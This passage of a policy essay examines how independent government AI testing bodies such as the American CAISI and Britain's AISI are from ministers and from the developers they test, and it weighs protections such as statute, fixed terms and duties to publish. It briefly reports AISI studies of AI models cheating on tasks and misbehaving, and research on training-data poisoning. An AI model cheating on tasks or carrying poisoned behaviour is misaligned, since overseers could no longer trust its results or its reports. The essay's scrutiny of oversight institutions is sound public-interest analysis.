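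In the United States, CAISI could run the same study, because biosecurity is one of its assigned tasks. The result would not make the model a "covered frontier model", because the executive order bases that label only on cyber abilities. But the model might already be under review for its hacking skills, and White House officials could ask the company to delay the release within a day or two of seeing the result. If the company refused, the Commerce Department might try export controls, as it did in June, though the legal basis for doing so is uncertain. The public might never see the range or learn which number worried the officials. The draft SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary clear legal power to stop the release.

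In the EU, the developer would already have had to notify the Commission of the model and assess the risk itself. It is less certain that the AI Office would have the model three weeks before release. If the Office got the same result a month after launch, it would start a dialogue with the developer, which might promise better filters. The Commission could make that promise binding. If the developer refused, the Office could order it to reduce the risk or restrict the model, and the Commission could fine it.

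The company's lawyers would then point to the bottom of the range and argue that five points is hardly more than a good textbook provides. To halve the margin of error, the Office would need about four times as many participants, or 240 people. Recruiting and testing them could take months, during which the public would be using the model unless the Office restricted it on the evidence it already had.

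If the company had published the model's weights at launch, the Commission could still order European websites to stop offering them, but people who had already downloaded the model would keep their copies.

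## Independence from politicians and companies

Test results on a frontier model matter to ministers, who may have to act on them, and to the developer, which wants to sell the model. A testing body can be independent of these people in four ways:

- Independence from ministers means that politicians cannot dictate a result or punish staff for an unwelcome one.
- Independence from the companies tested means that a developer cannot shape a finding by offering or withholding access, money or jobs.
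- Independence in funding means that nobody can use the body's budget to reward or punish what it finds.
- Freedom to publish means that the body can release its findings without permission from people they might embarrass.

An elected government can still choose what its testers study, for example by telling them to study cyberattacks before bias. But it interferes with their results if it tells them to call a model harmless. The difference is harder to see when ministers drop a subject because they expect bad news.

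A body can have one kind of independence without the others because different people control its staff, access, money and publications. The American centre, CAISSI, gets its core budget from Congress, so developers cannot cut its funding, but it needs their consent to test a closed model before release. METR is a private non-profit, so no minister can dismiss its head, but Anthropic decided how much time it had with Mythos 5.1. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) often publishes results that developers would not have chosen to advertise, although it is part of a government department and no law protects its right to publish them.

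### The American centre in 2026

Most of the changes at the centre, which was called CAISI until the autumn, happened within about seven months. Several are known only from anonymous sources.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| April | Collin Burns becomes director and loses the post within days, and Chris Fall replaces him | The Commerce Department confirmed Fall's selection, but accounts of the White House's role rest on anonymous sources |
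| May | The department removes details of its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website | Press report |
| 9 June | *The Wall Street Journal* reports that officials have told the centre to pause public reports on models | Anonymous sources |
| 26 June | A Republican senator asks the White House to let the centre publish | Public letter |
| 20 July | Fall resigns, and the head of NIST becomes acting director | Named spokespeople |
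| 13 August | A senior House Democrat asks the commerce secretary to explain these events | Public letter |
| 12 October | The Information reports a plan to move three senior officials to the White House | Anonymous officials |
| 8 November | The Associated Press reports that the centre's officials have been asked to report informally to a White House office | Two anonymous former officials |

#### Two directors

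Burns had worked at OpenAI and, most recently, at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Defense Department over military use of its models. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed him four days into the job. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported instead that the Commerce Department chose someone else before Burns had completed the formalities of joining. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a *Washington Post* report that the White House acted after realising he had worked for Anthropic.

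Burns had a possible conflict of interest. American ethics rules generally keep officials out of matters involving a recent employer for a year, so he might have needed a waiver to take part in tests of Anthropic's models. But the government could have checked his employment history before choosing him, and a rule against conflicts would apply to every developer. Yet in July Transformer still listed Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning its models, as the centre's head of AI safety. If the *Post*'s account is right, the White House objected to one company in particular, which looks more like a political test than an ethical one.

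Fall was well qualified. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and spent three years as a vice president at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). He had also advised the deputy commerce secretary, so the department's leaders already knew him. In May, Axios reported, he called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI.

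Named spokespeople confirmed Fall's resignation but gave no reason. An unnamed Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary. That may be true, but in its April statement, as Mitchell quoted it, the department called him the "next Director" and mentioned no time limit. The acting director, Arvind Raman, had taken over NIST only three weeks before the resignation. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still vacant in early November.

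#### What the centre stopped publishing

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the *Journal*, reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre in June to pause its public reports while the government put Executive Order 14409 into effect. The officials wanted the pause because they were increasingly worried that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre could still test models and share results inside the government. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the report, saying that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI policy.

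The centre has continued to publish some of its work, so the Associated Press's later statement that it "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. NIST released the centre's assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July, more than five weeks after the reported instruction. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on another Chinese model, came out the same month. The centre has since published guidance on handling incidents and a draft on measuring how much AI helps its users.

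NIST's list of the centre's publications includes no assessments of American models from after June and hardly any from before, apart from joint work with Britain under the centre's original name. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, so it was already keeping most of its results private before the reported June instruction to do so. That instruction may therefore have changed less than the headlines suggested, but it made the centre less likely to start publishing results on American models.

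#### Questions from Congress

Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on 26 June, before the August date that the Associated Press gave for Congress's questions. He asked them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings help American researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models. Budd also supported the NSA's new role in testing, so he was not objecting to secrecy in general.

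Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on a House committee that studies competition with China, asked the commerce secretary to justify the changes of director, the missing web page and the block on reports. He wrote that the White House had ousted both Fall and Burns, although the department had announced that Fall resigned.

Citing press reports, Khanna complained mainly that the centre's latest published evaluations did not cover how far Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and censorship. The administration's AI Action Plan directs the centre to study this and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". The omission does not look like a favour to American companies, which would probably benefit from such findings. The centre may have had too few staff, or officials may have had diplomatic reasons, but the department has not publicly explained why the subject was left out.

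### Muted findings or more influence?

Critics fear that officials close to the president will alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the AP that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would carry out policy on such powerful technology. Others think that the move closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money.

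Some evidence supports the favourable reading, because the centre had little influence where it was. Transformer described it as peripheral to the June decisions to block Anthropic's models and restrict OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Fall was reportedly briefed on the technical abilities of Anthropic's model, and his staff apparently tested it days before it went offline. But the outcome depended more on a struggle among the president's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Reuters also reported that a White House official told The Information the centre's leadership was moved because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

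Britain is a more encouraging example of a safety body with close ties to politicians. Jade Leung advised the prime minister on AI while she was AISI's chief technology officer, and a former chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ became the institute's interim director in September 2025. Transformer judged that AISI had more influence across government than CAISI, its American counterpart. It also noted that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their models that summer credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. AISI had several times as much money and staff as CAISI, which may explain the difference better than its political connections do.

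Still, the advantages of closeness depend on who manages the centre. If both anonymous accounts are correct, Cairncross helped to stop the centre's reports in June and is now one of the two people its senior officials will answer to. A tester who wants to publish an awkward result would then need approval from someone who has already opposed publication.

These accounts describe officials influencing who led the centre and what the public could read, but none alleges that an official changed a test result. Influence over publication can do much of the damage that altering results would do, because a president can release the favourable findings and keep the others secret. Security is a weak justification for a blanket pause, because the pause also covers reports that would not help attackers.

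### Dependence on the companies tested

Both governments have close links with the companies whose models they test. In Britain, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft help pay for AISI's Alignment Project. The money goes to outside researchers, and AISI's main budget comes from the Treasury. Losing the companies' money would therefore not close the testing programme, but it could embarrass the institute, which has presented the project as a success. AISI has also worked with Anthropic on research into how attackers can poison training data.

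Joint research with companies gives AISI knowledge that it could hardly get alone, and both sides may want to publish the results. This creates a conflict when the same people later have to judge the company's product. A researcher who has spent six months on a paper with a company's engineers may find it harder to write that the company's safeguards are poor. AISI could reduce this problem by not assigning staff to test the models of companies they do research with, although a small team may not always have enough people.

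In the United States, Anthropic has offered to lend the government staff and computing power for testing. NIST describes CAISI as "industry's primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing and joint research. This role helps companies, but it encourages the centre to treat them as clients. The centre has to keep them satisfied enough to sign voluntary agreements while also telling them what is wrong with their models.

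Staff move between these bodies and the developers because few other employers have people who know how frontier models work. AISI's former chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from a developer, and a government that refused to make such hires would lose much of the expertise it needs.

Staff's future jobs may be the harder problem. A tester who earns £100,000 and hopes to earn several times as much at a developer has a reason to avoid offending it, even if nobody has offered a bribe or mentioned a job. British rules on outside appointments can make departing officials wait before they take certain jobs or bar them from lobbying for a time. But long waiting periods would put off recruits, since many of the institute's appointments last only two years.

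Companies may also review reports before publication, as OpenAI does with its private testers, although neither government has published its own terms. Review can catch mistakes and remove instructions for an attack, but it is a problem if the company can also soften conclusions. Outsiders who see only the final version cannot tell which kind of change the company requested.

Companies probably influence testers most through their control of access to their models. A developer that objects to an unfavourable report on one model could withhold all its future ones. Testers therefore have to weigh the public benefit of including a harsh sentence against years of access, and they may leave the sentence out even without pressure from the company.

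AISI's publications are some evidence that it has resisted this temptation. In summer 2026 it published its study of cheating, in which OpenAI's models had the highest rates, and its report on the misbehaviour of Anthropic's Mythos 5. OpenAI continued to give AISI access after the cheating study, and the interruption that autumn came from a White House request. So at least some developers will accept public criticism.

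These cases provide less evidence about milder forms of influence, such as a delayed report, a gentler summary or a subject that testers decide not to raise. The drafts and the companies' comments are private. If AISI published a short note with each report stating what the developer had asked it to change, readers could judge the developer's influence.

### Ways to protect independence

Governments have long had to protect auditors, statisticians, accident investigators and other officials who report unwelcome facts. The table gives estimates of how far five common protections would help a technical safety body with each of the four kinds of independence.

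| Protection | From ministers | From companies | In funding | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis in statute | Strong | Only with a legal right of access | Weak | Only with a duty to publish |
| Fixed term for the director | Strong if removal is difficult | Some, with limits on later jobs | None | Some |
| Duty to publish | Some | Strong | None | Strong |
| Outside review | Some | Some | None | Some, if the reviewers can publish |
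| Scrutiny by parliament | Some | Little | Some | Some |

#### Statute and funding

When a body is established by statute, ministers cannot on their own close it or change its tasks. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee considered in June, would give the American centre this protection and authorise $20 million a year, twice its regular budget, according to Transformer. Congress would still have to approve the spending separately, so a hostile majority could withhold the centre's funding without repealing the law.

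The bill would also require a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. Some legislators have discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, State or War, because the Commerce Department's main purpose is to promote economic growth. A move might reduce that conflict of interest but create others. The Energy Department, for example, has supercomputing agreements with AI companies. Moving the centre would also do little to protect it from the White House, because the president can dismiss any cabinet secretary.

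Legislators could better protect a safety body's funding by charging AI developers a compulsory fee. The US Food and Drug Administration gets nearly half its money from fees under laws that Congress renews every five years. Unlike a donor to a voluntary programme, a single drug company cannot withdraw its share because it dislikes a decision. The industry as a whole still has some influence because it takes part in negotiations over the fees and how the agency will use them.

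#### Fixed terms

The head of the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, serves a 15-year term, and the president cannot dismiss him. A fixed term gives an official much less independence if the president can end it early. The commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics has a four-year term, but President Trump dismissed Commissioner Erika McEntarfer in August 2025, hours after the bureau published weak employment figures.

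A protected term could have prevented Burns's removal if he had already formally taken office, but it would not have kept Fall from resigning. It could also leave a body with a poor director for years, so the law would need to allow dismissal for misconduct or serious failure, with published reasons. Because AI changes quickly, a term of four or five years seems more sensible than fifteen.

#### A duty to publish

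Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which forecasts the public finances, shows how a duty to publish can work inside government. The law requires it to produce forecasts at least twice a year, and the chancellor cannot withhold a forecast for being embarrassing. American accident investigators must also make their reports public.

The law could require a body to publish a list of the AI models it has tested, with a summary of each result, within, say, 90 days of a model's release. The body could withhold details that would help an attacker, but it would have to state that it had done so and set a date for reviewing the decision. The public would then know how many of the American centre's evaluations concerned American models.

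This duty would also protect testers from companies, because no developer could bargain for silence. But while access is voluntary, a developer that dislikes publicity could refuse to take part, so the duty would work best with a legal right to test.

A body can do part of this without a law. In July the AI Security Institute announced that it intended to test Kimi K3 in the same way as earlier open models once the weights were public. After such an announcement, people will notice if the body publishes no result.

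#### Outside review and parliament

Outside reviewers can find errors and signs of pressure that a body would not report itself. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, have reviewed NIST's laboratories for decades, and a similar panel could examine CAISI's methods and a sample of its unpublished results. Some members would need security clearance. None should have financial ties to developers, though this would rule out many of the best-qualified people. AISI discussed a review of its July accident with METR, which knows the subject well but relies on developers for access.

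Legislators can ask questions in public, but their power to get answers depends on whether they act alone or through a committee. Budd and Khanna wrote as individual members, and officials can ignore such letters with few consequences. A congressional committee can compel witnesses and documents if its majority agrees. Democrats will control the House committees from January 2027, so questions like Khanna's may become harder to avoid.

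Staff at Britain's AISI are civil servants, who give evidence on behalf of ministers and under their direction, so a researcher who disagrees with the government cannot freely say so to MPs. Parliament has partly solved this problem for the Office for Budget Responsibility by requiring the chancellor to get the consent of the House of Commons Treasury Committee to appoint or dismiss its chair. Giving the science committee the same power over AISI's director would require legislation, but the institute would not have to become a regulator.
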